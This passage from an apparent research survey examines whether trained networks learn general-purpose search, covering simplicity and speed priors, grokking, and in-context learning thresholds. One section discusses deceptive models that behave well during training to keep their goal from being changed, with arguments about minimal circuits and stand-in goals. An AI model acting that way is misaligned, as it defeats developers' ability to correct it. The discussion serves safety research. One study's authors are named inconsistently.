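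In *What's General-Purpose Search*, John Wentworth (posting as johnswentworth, 2022) added that a network can generate heuristics by ignoring some constraints and solving the easier problem that remains, so it needn't store a separate heuristic for every task. If you ignore a maze's walls, for instance, the shortest route is a straight line, so straight-line distance to the exit is a reasonable guide to which branch to explore first. Search also tends to break a problem into smaller searches, as when a driver plans a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle by way of Sacramento. Wentworth expects this to favour one reusable planner that can take any goal as input.

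Vendrov found the point about heuristics persuasive and became much more willing to expect something like A*, a path-finding algorithm that explores the most promising branches first. He thought the point about smaller searches applied only to recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights. He still rejected the compression argument.

The limit on serial steps matters less now that language models can write out their reasoning. The model runs the same layers again for every token, so the limit applies to each token rather than to the whole answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes methods that use this extra compute to branch, evaluate and prune partial solutions.

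Training can also turn a search into a direct policy. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, whose network learned to match the move probabilities produced by a slow tree search. In the 2019 discussion, a defender of the original paper argued that AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, played chess at roughly International Master level without the tree search, which is strong but not superhuman. A critic replied that a larger network with more training could reach any level of play using heuristics alone.

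Another commenter found a game for which that seems false. Players take turns adding A or B to a string, and after each turn a hash function scrambles the string into an apparently random one. After ten turns, the first bit of the result decides the winner. There are only 1,024 ways to play from a given start, but no position looks more promising than another, so a player has to work through the possibilities. The critic accepted this and limited the claim to realistic tasks, which leaves open how many realistic tasks resemble the hash game.

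### What counts as search

Part of the dispute is over what "search" means. Vendrov uses the word for a process that evaluates several candidates and returns the best, and the more candidates a process considers, the more search-like it is. Wentworth uses it for a process that accepts any problem from a broad class and returns a good plan, however it arrives at the plan. A person who solves a hard problem by thinking about subproblems and analogies, and compares only a few dozen options, is searching in Wentworth's sense but hardly at all in Vendrov's.

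Vendrov takes his definition from Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019). A selection process can try out many options and keep one. A controller, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path and has to correct it along the way. Demski points out that the 2019 paper on mesa-optimizers covers only selection, although a powerful controller could also be badly misaligned. The categories can overlap. For example, a chess program controls the course of a game by searching through possible moves.

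Distance doubling is hard to classify as search or not search. It compares every midpoint and keeps the shortest distance, which resembles selection, but it never proposes a complete route and then rejects it. It also works for any start and exit, but only in mazes. *Searching for Search* (2022) concludes that researchers don't yet know what search is, and that possible search algorithms are much more varied than the usual examples.

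Wentworth's definition seems more useful for safety. A planner that accepts any goal can competently pursue the wrong one, whether or not it lists candidates. So even if Vendrov is right about enumeration, the main concern could remain. Vendrov thinks search generalizes more dangerously than control at the same level of capability, but he presents this as an intuition.

### Simple behaviours and parameter space

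Another defence of the compression argument is that simpler solutions occupy more of parameter space, so training that starts from a random point is more likely to end at one, even if it doesn't penalize length. Suppose a network has 10,000 weights of 8 bits each. If a solution depends on exact values for 1,000 of them, the other 9,000 can take any value, so 2^72,000 settings of the weights implement it. A solution that depends on 2,000 weights has 2^64,000 settings, so the simpler solution occupies 2^8,000 times as much of parameter space. Vladimir Nesov made the general argument in an exchange with Vendrov.

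Vendrov objected that if most weights were free, developers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100. In 2022, he estimated that they could shrink it only by a factor of about two before performance fell dramatically. Lucius Bushnaq answered that a region with half its directions free would already be enormous. The free directions may also be combinations of weights, in which case no individual weight could be removed. According to Bushnaq's calculations, solutions occupy more space when they use fewer independent features. That is a kind of simplicity, but Bushnaq was unsure that it matched program length.

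Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code for the algorithm that the weights implement, which isn't obviously the same as simplicity measured in parameter space. The difference could determine whether the argument favours search, because a step-by-step search that has to repeat itself in 120 layers constrains a great many weights, however short its code is. Joe Carlsmith complains that discussions of this subject are often vague about what simplicity means and how training selects for it.

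### Penalizing running time

If search is slow, perhaps developers could prevent its most dangerous forms by penalizing running time. The main worry is a deceptive model, which behaves well during training so that training will not change its goal. In *Open question*, Paul Christiano (2018) asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit (a fixed arrangement of logic gates) that solves a problem could be such a model. He suspected not, because a deceptive model uses gates to work out that it should perform well for now, and a circuit that simply performed well would not need those gates.

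Hubinger (2019) argues in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that this saving may not extend to models that the circuit creates. For a large set of tasks such as "classify this image, given these labelled examples", the smallest circuit may be one that trains a model on the examples and then runs it. A fast training procedure doesn't necessarily find the fastest model, so the model it finds could be deceptive on one of the tasks. Hubinger combines the tasks into a single task that begins by drawing one of them at random. The average performance is the same, so the same circuit is the smallest, and it would still be deceptive on that task.

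The proof depends almost entirely on its assumptions. A commenter noted that it uses no property specific to deception and doesn't require the circuit to perform search. The proof shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks misbehaves on one of them, it will also misbehave when the tasks are combined into one. It doesn't establish whether such a set exists.

Another commenter doubted that the smallest circuit would learn anything while running, because it could instead store the best policy for each task and look up the right one. Without a preference for simplicity, training might favor a giant lookup table over learning, since a lookup table can be very fast. In a predictable environment, the table needs to store only the moves along the best path.

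Hubinger replied that a circuit's size includes every gate in the table, whether or not a particular answer uses it, so the table should lose once there are enough tasks. As a rough illustration, if step-by-step search in the maze uses 10 gates per cell per round, it needs 10 × 225 × 120 = 270,000 gates. A table that uses 300 gates per maze becomes larger than that after 900 mazes, although it still gives its answer sooner. Penalizing size and penalizing delay can therefore favour different solutions. The critic agreed that a table would fail on an infinite set of inputs, but still expected very good heuristics to beat learning.

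*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) argues that strong enough preferences for both speed and simplicity would favour an aligned objective over a slightly simpler one that has to be pursued deceptively. But Hubinger and colleagues call a time penalty "a double-edged sword". It discourages search, but a network that searches anyway can save time by pursuing an easily computed stand-in for the intended goal. In the maze, for example, heading for the top right corner takes less computation than locating the green square.

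### What each side predicts

Neither side wrote about scarcity as such, but their arguments have different implications for each shortage.

| Shortage | Hubinger and colleagues | Vendrov |
|---|---|---|
| Few distinct tasks | Less search, unless a strong preference for short programs makes it the most compact solution | Whatever direct policy fits the budget best; search mainly where there are no shortcuts |
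| Small network | Unclear: more pressure to compress, but fewer algorithms available | Less search, because steps and memory are scarcer |
| Short training run | Search may be unaffordable or out of reach | No direct prediction |
| Little compute per answer | Less search, with more stand-in goals where it survives | Less search, except perhaps where there are no shortcuts |

The two arguments differ most clearly when data is scarce but compute per answer is ample. Under the compression argument, a general search procedure could emerge from very few tasks, while Vendrov's argument gives no reason to expect one if a direct policy can exploit regularities in the tasks. An experiment could test this by training equally deep networks on fewer and fewer mazes, all with the exit in the same corner, and then moving the exit. Networks that still found it would have learned a general procedure, but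 only inspecting them could show whether it was a search.

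## Small networks on tasks with an exact rule

An experiment that removes training examples step by step is easiest to interpret when the task has one known rule. Addition modulo a prime is the standard choice. With the prime 113, the network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must output the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, so 100 and 50 give 37. There are 113², or 12,769, possible pairs. Researchers train the network on some of them and test it on the rest.

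### Grokking

In 2021, Alethea Power and colleagues noticed that small transformers trained on such tasks often answer every training question correctly but fail on held-out ones, then learn to answer those too after much more training. They called this grokking. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured delays ranging from 100 to more than 100,000 training steps.

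In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what the networks eventually learn. The network represents each number as a set of angles and combines the angles using trigonometric identities, so sums wrap around as hours do on a clock. This mechanism strengthens gradually during the long plateau, so the jump in test accuracy is more sudden than the learning behind it.

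### Circuit efficiency and the critical dataset size

Why does a network that already answers every training question correctly keep changing? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the change to weight decay. Their training objective is

prediction loss + (α/2)‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ is the weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) and α sets the strength of weight decay. The network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit. Raising the logit of the correct answer makes the network more confident and lowers the prediction loss, but it usually takes larger weights, which increase the second term.

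Suppose the network contains two circuits, or internal mechanisms, that both fit the training set, one by storing the answers and the other by computing them. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with a small weight norm. Even when every training answer is already correct, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other.

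Grokking occurs only if the rule circuit is more efficient than the storing circuit and slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables whose strengths gradient descent could adjust. When they made the rule circuit less efficient, the test loss never fell. When both circuits learned at the same speed, the test loss fell along with the training loss.

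The storing circuit needs more weight norm to fit each additional unrelated answer at the same level of confidence, while the rule circuit needs a fixed amount. Code length follows the same pattern in the two-part code. The two circuits are equally efficient at what Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size.

To measure the weight norm each mechanism needs, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorized, and others on enough data that the trigonometric mechanism produced over 95 percent of the logits. At a given logit, the weight norm rose with dataset size in the memorizing networks but not in the rule networks. The norm also depended heavily on the random starting weights, and the most efficient memorizing circuits needed less norm than some rule circuits.

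### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

The theory also predicts that a network can lose a rule it has already learned. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full dataset until they learned the rule, then continued training on a small subset of it. When the subset was below a certain size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. The drop was sharp and happened at the same subset size regardless of the strength of weight decay. The theory predicts this because weight decay penalizes both circuits equally.

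Ungrokking is strong evidence for the account because it rules out a simpler explanation, that small datasets contain too little information to reveal the rule. These networks had already learned the rule, and training on fewer examples made them memorize the examples instead.

Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and training might end with a mixture of both. Varma and colleagues tried 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, with ten random starts each. At least six of the 200 runs ended in what they call semi-grokking, a delayed rise to middling test accuracy (83 percent in one case). Other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalized fully.

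In those long runs, scarce data and scarce compute can combine. The time to grok rises faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks. With slightly more data than the critical size, a network can therefore still rely on a stored table when its compute runs out, even though further training would replace the table with the rule.

### Later tests of the account

In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) confirmed semi-grokking and found that the critical dataset size depends on the network. A transformer with a hidden size of 64 (the length of its internal vectors) needed about 3,000 examples to generalize almost perfectly, and one with a hidden size of 32 needed about 4,000. Networks too small to store the whole training set instead memorized part of it, then began to generalize while their training accuracy was still rising.

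In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) tested whether grokking begins once a network is large enough to memorize its training answers. They trained transformers on half of the possible questions in modular division. The transformers could store about 0.785 bits per parameter, so memorizing the training answers for the prime 113 takes roughly 55,000 parameters. Networks larger than this often generalized immediately, without memorizing first.

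Learning speed predicted grokking better than storage capacity did. Song and Ye measured how long each network took to learn the rule and how long it took to memorize random labels with the same information content. Larger networks memorized much faster. Across ten primes, grokking began at about the network size where memorizing became faster than learning the rule, although the predicted size was typically about 48 percent too high.

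Cutting compute can therefore have opposite effects. A smaller network may skip the memorizing phase, but a large network may never get past it if training is stopped early.

Kataria varied the width, data, learning rate and weight decay of simple feed-forward networks in 384 combinations. Doubling the share of questions used for training cut the number of steps needed to generalize to about a quarter. Each step processed the entire training set, so the total compute fell by about half. Doubling the width cut the number of steps by a factor of only 1.2, and each step took about four times as much compute.

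#### Is weight norm the cause?

The evidence on weight norm itself is mixed. Kataria tracked 14 runs in which the network generalized well after it memorized the training data. The norm fell between those two points in every run, typically to 42 percent of its earlier value. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that five networks of the same width generalized at similar norms despite differences in design and training.

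Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, held the weight norm fixed throughout training. The networks generalized at every norm in the main range tested, but raising the norm by 10 percent of its usual value at the transition roughly doubled the time they took to generalize. A falling norm therefore speeds up grokking in these networks but is not necessary for it.

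In other experiments the norm rises. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites a case of modular addition without weight decay in which the norm grew as the network generalized. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) saw the same in *When Data Falls Short*, where they trained networks to match the output probabilities of a teacher network that had already grokked addition with a different prime. These student networks generalized from 20 percent of the possible questions, too few for ordinary training to succeed. The teacher's probabilities carry information that the answers alone lack, so the result doesn't refute the critical size for ordinary training.

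Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete because grokking can occur without weight decay, and they suggest that gradient descent itself has a similar regularizing effect. The claim that memorizing the training data loses its advantage as the dataset grows has held up better than the claim that weight norm determines which circuit the network uses.

### Repeating examples within a fixed training budget

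More distinct examples helped in the experiments so far, but Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent Properties with Repeated Examples*, found that having more distinct examples can hurt when the training budget is fixed. They trained transformers with 35 million parameters to multiply two integers between 1 and a million and give the remainder after dividing by 67. Every network processed 600 million examples, counting repeats, so the compute was the same and only the number of distinct examples differed.

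| Distinct examples | Average uses of each | Average accuracy | Networks reaching 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 600 | 1.6% | 0 of 5 |
| 5 million | 120 | 3.8% | 0 of 5 |
| 10 million | 60 | 4.4% | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 24 | 40.4% | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 12 | 59.5% | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 6 | 5.4% | 0 of 30 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 3.0% | 0 of 30 |

The networks trained on single-use examples learned only to answer 0 every time, which is right about 3 percent of the time. The networks with 10 million examples or fewer overfitted. Charton and Kempe then extended training to 2 billion examples, counting repeats. Five of 19 networks with 100 million distinct examples learned the task, and none with an unlimited supply did.

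Repeating training examples also helped on two other problems. The first was finding the greatest common divisor of two integers, scored by how many divisors up to 100 the network recognized. After about a billion training examples, networks that reused 25 million distinct examples recognized 62 divisors on average, compared with 27 for networks that saw only fresh examples. The second was computing the eigenvalues of 10 by 10 matrices, which had taken eight-layer transformers in earlier work. Four of 30 four-layer networks learned to do this from repeated data, and none of five learned it from fresh data.

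#### Two-set training

In two-set training, Charton and Kempe repeated only a small random set of examples often and mixed it with examples they used once or a few times. For multiplication, they used 25 million examples 18 times each and another 150 million once. The total, counting repeats, was again 600 million, but accuracy rose to 92 percent.

On the task of computing greatest common divisors, the best set of examples to repeat was tiny. With 100 million distinct examples and a training budget of 600 million examples, repeating 50,000 of the distinct examples 3,000 times each raised the score from 27 to 69. Each repeated example appeared only once in every 200,000 training examples on average.

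Selecting supposedly informative examples to repeat brought little or no improvement, and replacing the repeated set after 10 to 100 uses made no difference. But the networks failed to learn when each batch came entirely from the repeated set or entirely from the other set, instead of mixing the two.

These results differ from grokking in that the networks needed millions of examples and showed no long delay between fitting and generalizing. Charton and Kempe suggested that memorizing might itself help learning, but did not identify a mechanism.

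### Why a small sample can speed up learning

In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism that does not depend on remembering useful examples. They study the "small-versus-large gap", in which training on fewer distinct examples reaches the same performance with less compute. They find this gap in modular addition, sparse parity, linear regression from examples in the input, and a task where the answer depends on one hidden direction in the input.

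Sparse parity gives the clearest numbers. Each input is a list of 20 values, all +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of six of them, which the network has to discover. Liu and colleagues compared training on all 2^20 possible inputs (about a million) with training on a random 2^14 (16,384). Each step used the whole training set.

Training took 1,500 steps on the small sample and more than 2,000 on the full population. Each step on the small sample also used 1/64 as much compute, which accounts for most of the roughly hundredfold total saving. The smaller number of steps is surprising, because a gradient computed from every possible input has no sampling error.

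#### Accidental correlations and layer growth

Liu and colleagues explain this with a simplified network for parity with two relevant inputs:

f(x) = a × ½(w·x)² − 1

The first-layer weights w have to identify the relevant inputs, and the second-layer weight a scales the result. The gradient for w is proportional to a, which starts out very small in a wide network, so the first layer learns slowly until a grows.

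With d inputs, the signal that makes a grow is about 1/d on the full population. On a random sample of N examples, accidental correlations provide a signal of about 1/√N. If d is 100 and N is 900, the signals are about 1/100 and 1/30, so a grows roughly three times as fast on the sample. Liu and colleagues prove that, if the network is wide enough, training on a small sample and then switching to the full population can take fewer steps than using the full population throughout.

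A control experiment supports this explanation. The researchers trained networks on a small set with random labels before switching to a large set with correct ones. The speedup and the growth of the second layer relative to the first were both about the same as when the small set had correct labels. The benefit of the first phase therefore did not come from learning the rule.

Adjusting the layers directly had a similar effect. For parity, shrinking the first layer's starting weights and enlarging the others could close the gap completely, and using separate learning rates for the two layers greatly reduced it. Repetition therefore seems to correct a poorly scaled training set-up without manual tuning. Liu and colleagues found larger gaps in deeper networks and on harder tasks, and smaller gaps in wider networks. They don't expect to see the effect directly in much ordinary web text, which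 already contains many duplicates and lacks these tasks' clear structure.

### The fastest dataset size

If a network memorizes when it has too few examples and learns more slowly when it has too many, it should learn fastest from a training set of some intermediate size. Lee and No (2026) found such a size in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*. They trained a transformer on the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which aligns two strings by filling in a table of scores. Each entry depends on three neighbouring entries and on whether two letters match. The transformer received two five-letter strings and had to produce the entire 6 by 6 table without an error.

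So and colleagues trained networks on datasets of 200 to 100,000 examples. They distinguished the critical size, the smallest at which networks reach the required accuracy, from the optimal size, at which networks reach it in the fewest updates. The optimal size was larger than the critical size but well below 100,000. Each update used 160 examples at every dataset size, so fewer updates also meant less compute. The averages leave out runs that never reached the required accuracy.

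The pattern is not universal. On three-digit multiplication, more data speeded up learning at first and then made little difference.

To see how memorization affects training speed, So and colleagues added four random bits, which a network can only memorize, to the end of each alignment table. With larger datasets, the network learned the table before the random bits, even though the table is much longer, and the bits took longer to memorize as examples were added. Fitting details specific to each example may therefore slow training even when the network is learning the rule.

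A second experiment used Rule 90, a cellular automaton in which a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. In random rows, neither neighbour alone predicts the result. A small sample contains chance imbalances that make one neighbour slightly predictive, and these fade as the sample grows. When So and colleagues deliberately created such imbalances by training on 20-cell rows with 13 to 15 ones, the network learned the rule faster, even though they tested it on ordinary random rows.

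They also compared two datasets of 2,000 rows, one balanced to remove the single-neighbour clues from the automaton's first step. Networks took longer on average to fit the balanced dataset. However, the comparison measured training accuracy, not generalization, and balancing changed other properties of the rows. Liu and colleagues removed similar clues from their parity samples, and the speedup remained. Accidental clues probably help with some rules, but they can't fully explain the speedup.

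### How scarcity can both hinder and help

Charton and Kempe trained networks on multiplication with the same training budget but different numbers of distinct examples. With 10 million examples, the networks overfitted. With 25 or 50 million, some found the rule, but with 100 million or more, none did. When there is too little data, storing the examples is a better way to fit the training set than learning the rule. Once there is enough data to prevent this, moderate repetition can reduce the compute needed to find the rule.

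This also helps reconcile Kataria's results with those of Liu and colleagues. Kataria's tasks have fewer than 13,000 possible questions, so even the largest training set was small, and adding data mainly made the networks less likely to store answers. The parity task has a million possible inputs, and a sample of 16,384 was enough to learn the rule.

The best amount of data also depends on the compute budget. Charton and Kempe trained networks to compute greatest common divisors and got the best results from 1 to 5 million distinct examples when the budget was 30 million examples, counting repeats. The best size rose to 10 million for budgets of 150 to 300 million, and to 25 million for budgets from 450 million to about a billion. Networks improved faster at first on small datasets but eventually overfitted them. Two-set training is meant to keep the fast early progress by repeating some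 examples, and to prevent overfitting with the rest of the data.

### What one exact rule leaves out

A network can fit modular addition data in essentially two ways, by memorizing a table or by learning the rule. Varma and colleagues say their explanation relies on there being no circuits in between. Language has many intermediate circuits, since spelling, grammar, facts and arithmetic each call for different ones, which vary in efficiency and in how fast a network learns them. Modular addition also has no close equivalent to the shortcuts that solve most mazes but fail on a few, so its sharp transitions are a poor guide to how scarcity affects heuristics.

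Huang and colleagues trained networks on modular addition and a pure memorization task together, a setup a little closer to language. With the memorization task added, the networks had to be about 1,570 times larger to generalize on addition. A critical size measured on an isolated rule may therefore change greatly when the same weights also have to store facts.

These experiments also provide little evidence about search. The trigonometric mechanism for addition computes an answer without comparing candidates, and the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm fills in its table by a fixed procedure. Most of these networks learned a single task, so adding examples did not increase the task diversity on which Hubinger and colleagues' argument for search depends.

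## In-context learning experiments: number of tasks against length of training

A transformer trained on many related tasks can often do a new one after reading a few worked examples in its input, with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. Experiments on it can vary the number of training tasks separately from the number of training examples, which isn't possible with a single arithmetic rule. Researchers can also calculate how a perfect memorizer and a perfect generalizer would answer, then check which a trained network resembles.

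### Two predictors

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression. Each sequence contains up to 16 pairs of an input x and a target y. The input is a list of eight random numbers, and the target is a weighted sum of them plus some noise:

y = w·x + noise

The eight slopes in w define the task and stay the same throughout a sequence. Before training, the researchers drew M sets of slopes from a bell curve, and every training sequence used one of those M tasks. The inputs and noise were new each time, so the network never saw the same sequence twice, and only the number of tasks was limited.

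The best strategy for the training tasks is to know all M of them and work out which one is in use. This memorizing predictor estimates the slopes as a weighted average of the stored tasks:

w_mem = sum over tasks of p_i × w_i, with p_i proportional to exp(−E_i / 2σ²)

Here E_i is task i's total squared error on the examples so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The predictor's Bayesian prior (its assumption before seeing any examples) is that the task must be one of the M tasks.

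The generalizing predictor has a prior that covers every task the bell curve could produce. The best estimate is then ridge regression, which chooses the slopes that minimize the squared error plus σ² times the squared size of w:

w_gen = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

The rows of X are the inputs so far, y is the list of targets, and I is the identity matrix. With one slope, the formula becomes Σxy / (Σx² + σ²).

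Suppose there is one slope, the training tasks have slopes −1 and 2, and σ² is 0.25. Every example has x = 1 and happens to have no noise. The two predictors then give these estimates:

| True slope | Examples seen | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (a training task) | 1 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| 2 (a training task) | 4 | 2.00 | 1.88 |
| 1 (a new task) | 1 | 1.99 | 0.80 |
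| 1 (a new task) | 4 | 2.00 | 0.94 |

The memorizing predictor identifies a training task after one example. On the new task, more examples only increase the probability it assigns to the wrong slope.

For any finite number of tasks, the memorizing predictor has a lower training loss than ridge regression because it uses the list of training tasks. A network that fully minimized its training loss would therefore always memorize. In modular addition, by contrast, a stored table fits the training answers no better than the rule does.

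### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer for 500,000 steps with 256 sequences per step, or 128 million sequences. When trained on up to about 64 tasks, it matched the memorizing predictor and did poorly on new tasks. When trained on more tasks, it approached ridge regression and did much better on new tasks than the memorizing predictor.

They then doubled and quadrupled the number of sequences per step without adding tasks. The extra training moved the network's predictions away from ridge regression when there were between 1,024 and 16,384 tasks, and closer to it when there were 32,768 or more. Doubling the number of steps instead gave the same threshold. Even at 32,768 tasks, the original run included about 3,900 sequences for each task, so the training data contained plenty of evidence about every one.

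One possible explanation is that the network stored blurred versions of too many tasks, and the blurring happened to help on new ones. The researchers tested this by giving the memorizing predictor the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks, but the transformer still outperformed it.

The threshold was about 2^14 tasks with eight slopes, 2^15 with 16 and 2^16 with 32, so it roughly doubled each time the number of slopes doubled. The number of tasks needed to cover the whole range of possible slopes grows exponentially with the number of slopes, so the network must have been doing something other than comparing new tasks with nearby stored ones.

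*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar transition mathematically for a simplified attention layer. With long inputs and ample training data, the gap between the layer's error on new tasks and its error on training tasks is proportional to 1 − k/d, where k is the number of training tasks and d is the number of slopes, so the gap disappears when k reaches d. With fewer tasks than slopes, the training tasks don't cover some directions, and the layer cannot learn about them.

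In both the theory and the experiments, the threshold grows in proportion to the number of slopes, but its size differs. The theory's threshold of k = d means eight tasks for eight slopes, thousands of times fewer than Raventós and colleagues found. The likely reason is that the simplified layer, unlike a full transformer, can't store a list of separate tasks and weigh them against each other, so memorizing helps it much less.

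The content of the tasks matters as well as their number. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, 2025) used the same kind of simplified layer and found that adding training tasks can increase the error on test tasks when the training and test tasks vary in different directions.

#### Network size and weight decay

A smaller, four-layer transformer had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, about an eighth of the larger network's. Making this small network wider or deeper raised its threshold, but widening the larger one had no effect. Huang and colleagues found the opposite with modular addition, where a wider network needed fewer examples to generalize. A plausible reason is that extra capacity in the regression experiments makes it easier to memorize the training tasks and so reach a lower training loss, while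 memorizing has no such advantage in modular addition.

Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but also made the networks less accurate. In Varma and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the strength of weight decay did not affect the dataset size at which networks lost the rule. This difference also makes sense if memorizing improves the training loss, because the result then depends on how large the penalty is compared with the improvement.

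### A race between two circuits

A network might settle on a predictor that fits its training data less well because it runs out of room to store tasks. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) found a different cause in a small network with one attention layer.

The dataset contained K items, each a random list of 63 numbers with a label of +1 or −1. Each sequence showed 100 labelled items, then repeated one of them without its label. The network could supply the missing label either by memorizing the label of every item or by finding the matching item in the sequence and copying its label. It memorized when K was well below about 10,000 and copied when K was well above that.

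Nguyen and Reddy modelled the network as two circuits whose outputs add together. The feed-forward layers memorize labels, and the attention layer copies them. The copying circuit appears suddenly after a long plateau, and without competition between the circuits, the length of the plateau doesn't depend on K, the number of items in the dataset. The time needed to memorize the dataset grows as K^0.7, so doubling K makes it about 1.6 times as long.

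The circuit that develops first removes most of the loss, which leaves little gradient to train the other. Memorizing finishes before copying appears when there are few items, but copying appears first when there are many. Capacity can't explain the threshold in this case, because separate tests showed that the feed-forward layers could memorize 50,000 items, five times the threshold.

The model also predicts that the threshold grows as sequence length to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43, because the time to learn copying is proportional to sequence length. In the full network the measured power was 1.41, so doubling the sequence length raises the threshold by a factor of about 2.7.

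Near the threshold, the random starting weights determined whether a network learned to copy. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks with K = 9,666, and most either learned to copy fairly early or never did.

Accidental patterns helped the copying circuit form, much as they sped up learning in Liu and colleagues' parity experiments. If a sequence has more +1 than −1 labels, the answer is slightly more likely to be +1, and this weak clue pushes the attention layer toward copying. When the researchers gave every sequence equal numbers of each label, far more networks failed to learn copying.

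### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the same transitions without referring to circuits. They treat training as a gradual accumulation of evidence for one predictor over the other, starting from a preference for the simpler one. The logarithm of the odds in favour of memorizing is

η = γ × t^(1−α) × ΔL − ln 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β)

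Here t is the number of training steps and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training tasks. K_mem and K_gen are the description lengths of the two predictors, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. The network's output should then be a mixture of the two predictions, with weight 1/(1 + e^−η) on the memorizing predictor's.

This is close to the two-part code. The memorizing predictor's loss advantage grows during training, while the difference in description length between the two predictors stays fixed. The memorizing predictor's description includes the list of tasks, so adding tasks makes the description longer. Early in training, the network generalizes unless there are very few tasks, because the difference in description length outweighs the loss advantage. It memorizes later, once the loss advantage is larger.

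The switch happens when η is zero. Suppose α is 0.5, the complexity term is 100 and γΔL is 1. The switch then happens at 100² = 10,000 steps. If adding tasks doubles the complexity term and halves the loss advantage ΔL, the switch happens at 400² = 160,000 steps, 16 times as many. Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed that the switching time grows faster than the number of tasks.

They tested the formula on linear regression, item classification, and sequences of coloured balls drawn from a limited set of urns. For each of 72 combinations of network and task settings, they fitted the three constants using some of the conditions in 11 training runs. The predicted and measured shares of memorizing had a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99. The fitted complexity penalty was smaller for wider networks, which memorized more.

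The description lengths come from compressing each predictor's code and data with ordinary software, so they don't depend on how easily a network learns each predictor. This is therefore better evidence for a preference for short programs than Marty and colleagues' experiment, which measured length by ease of learning. It is still not conclusive, because the exponent β rescales the lengths to fit the networks' behaviour, and in three classification settings the researchers had to multiply the length of the generalizing code by five.

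#### Does memorizing stop above the threshold?

Raventós and colleagues concluded that above the threshold, more training on the same tasks makes a network behave more like ridge regression. They also trained small networks four times as long, and the threshold did not change. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the implication that these networks have stopped moving toward memorizing.

The two groups disagree because they measured distance differently. Raventós and colleagues emphasized the distance between the network and ridge regression, which does shrink. Wurgaft and colleagues compared it with the distance between the network and the memorizing predictor. In their runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the network approached both predictors, but it approached the memorizing one faster. A partly trained network can approach both because it still makes errors that neither predictor would make, and correcting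 them brings it closer to each.

Their correction means that a threshold measured after a fixed amount of training may partly depend on the length of the run. It doesn't prove that every network would eventually memorize, because the runs lasted 100,000 steps and, by their formula, the switching time can approach infinity when the two predictors give nearly the same answers.

### Four phases of learning Markov chains

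Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examined the networks' internal workings and found evidence for both a race and a capacity limit. Their data came from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and a table of 100 transition probabilities. They trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state in sequences from K different chains.

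In the sequence A B A B A C A, four of the seven states are A, so a predictor that only counts states gives A the highest probability of coming next. A predictor that counts pairs gives B a probability of two thirds and A a probability of zero, because A has been followed by B twice, by C once and never by A. A memorizing predictor can use either kind of count to identify the chain that produced the sequence, then look up that chain's stored transition table.

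This gives four strategies, and Gibson and colleagues found a phase of training that matches each one:

| Phase | Information used from the sequence | Source of the prediction | Result on new chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | Counts of single states | The counts themselves | Works, but crudely |
| 2-Gen | Counts of adjacent pairs | The counts themselves | Optimal |
| 1-Mem | Counts of single states | A stored table | Fails |
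| 2-Mem | Counts of adjacent pairs | A stored table | Fails |

#### The circuits

To find the circuit behind each phase, the researchers replaced the signal between two parts of the network with its average value and measured how much the output changed. They repeated this for every connection.

In the 2-Gen phase, the network uses an induction head. The first attention layer marks each position with the state that came before it. The second layer finds positions whose mark matches the current state and reads the states there. In the example, it finds the positions just after each earlier A, which contain B, B and C. Language models also have induction heads, and repeated training text can damage them, as the section on repeated text describes.

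In the 2-Mem phase, the first layer also collects adjacent pairs, but the second averages information about all the pairs into a list of numbers called a task vector. The final feed-forward layer combines the task vector with the current state and produces the stored probabilities for that chain. Gibson and colleagues checked this by copying the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain into a sequence generated by another. The network then predicted using the transition table of the chain the vector came from.

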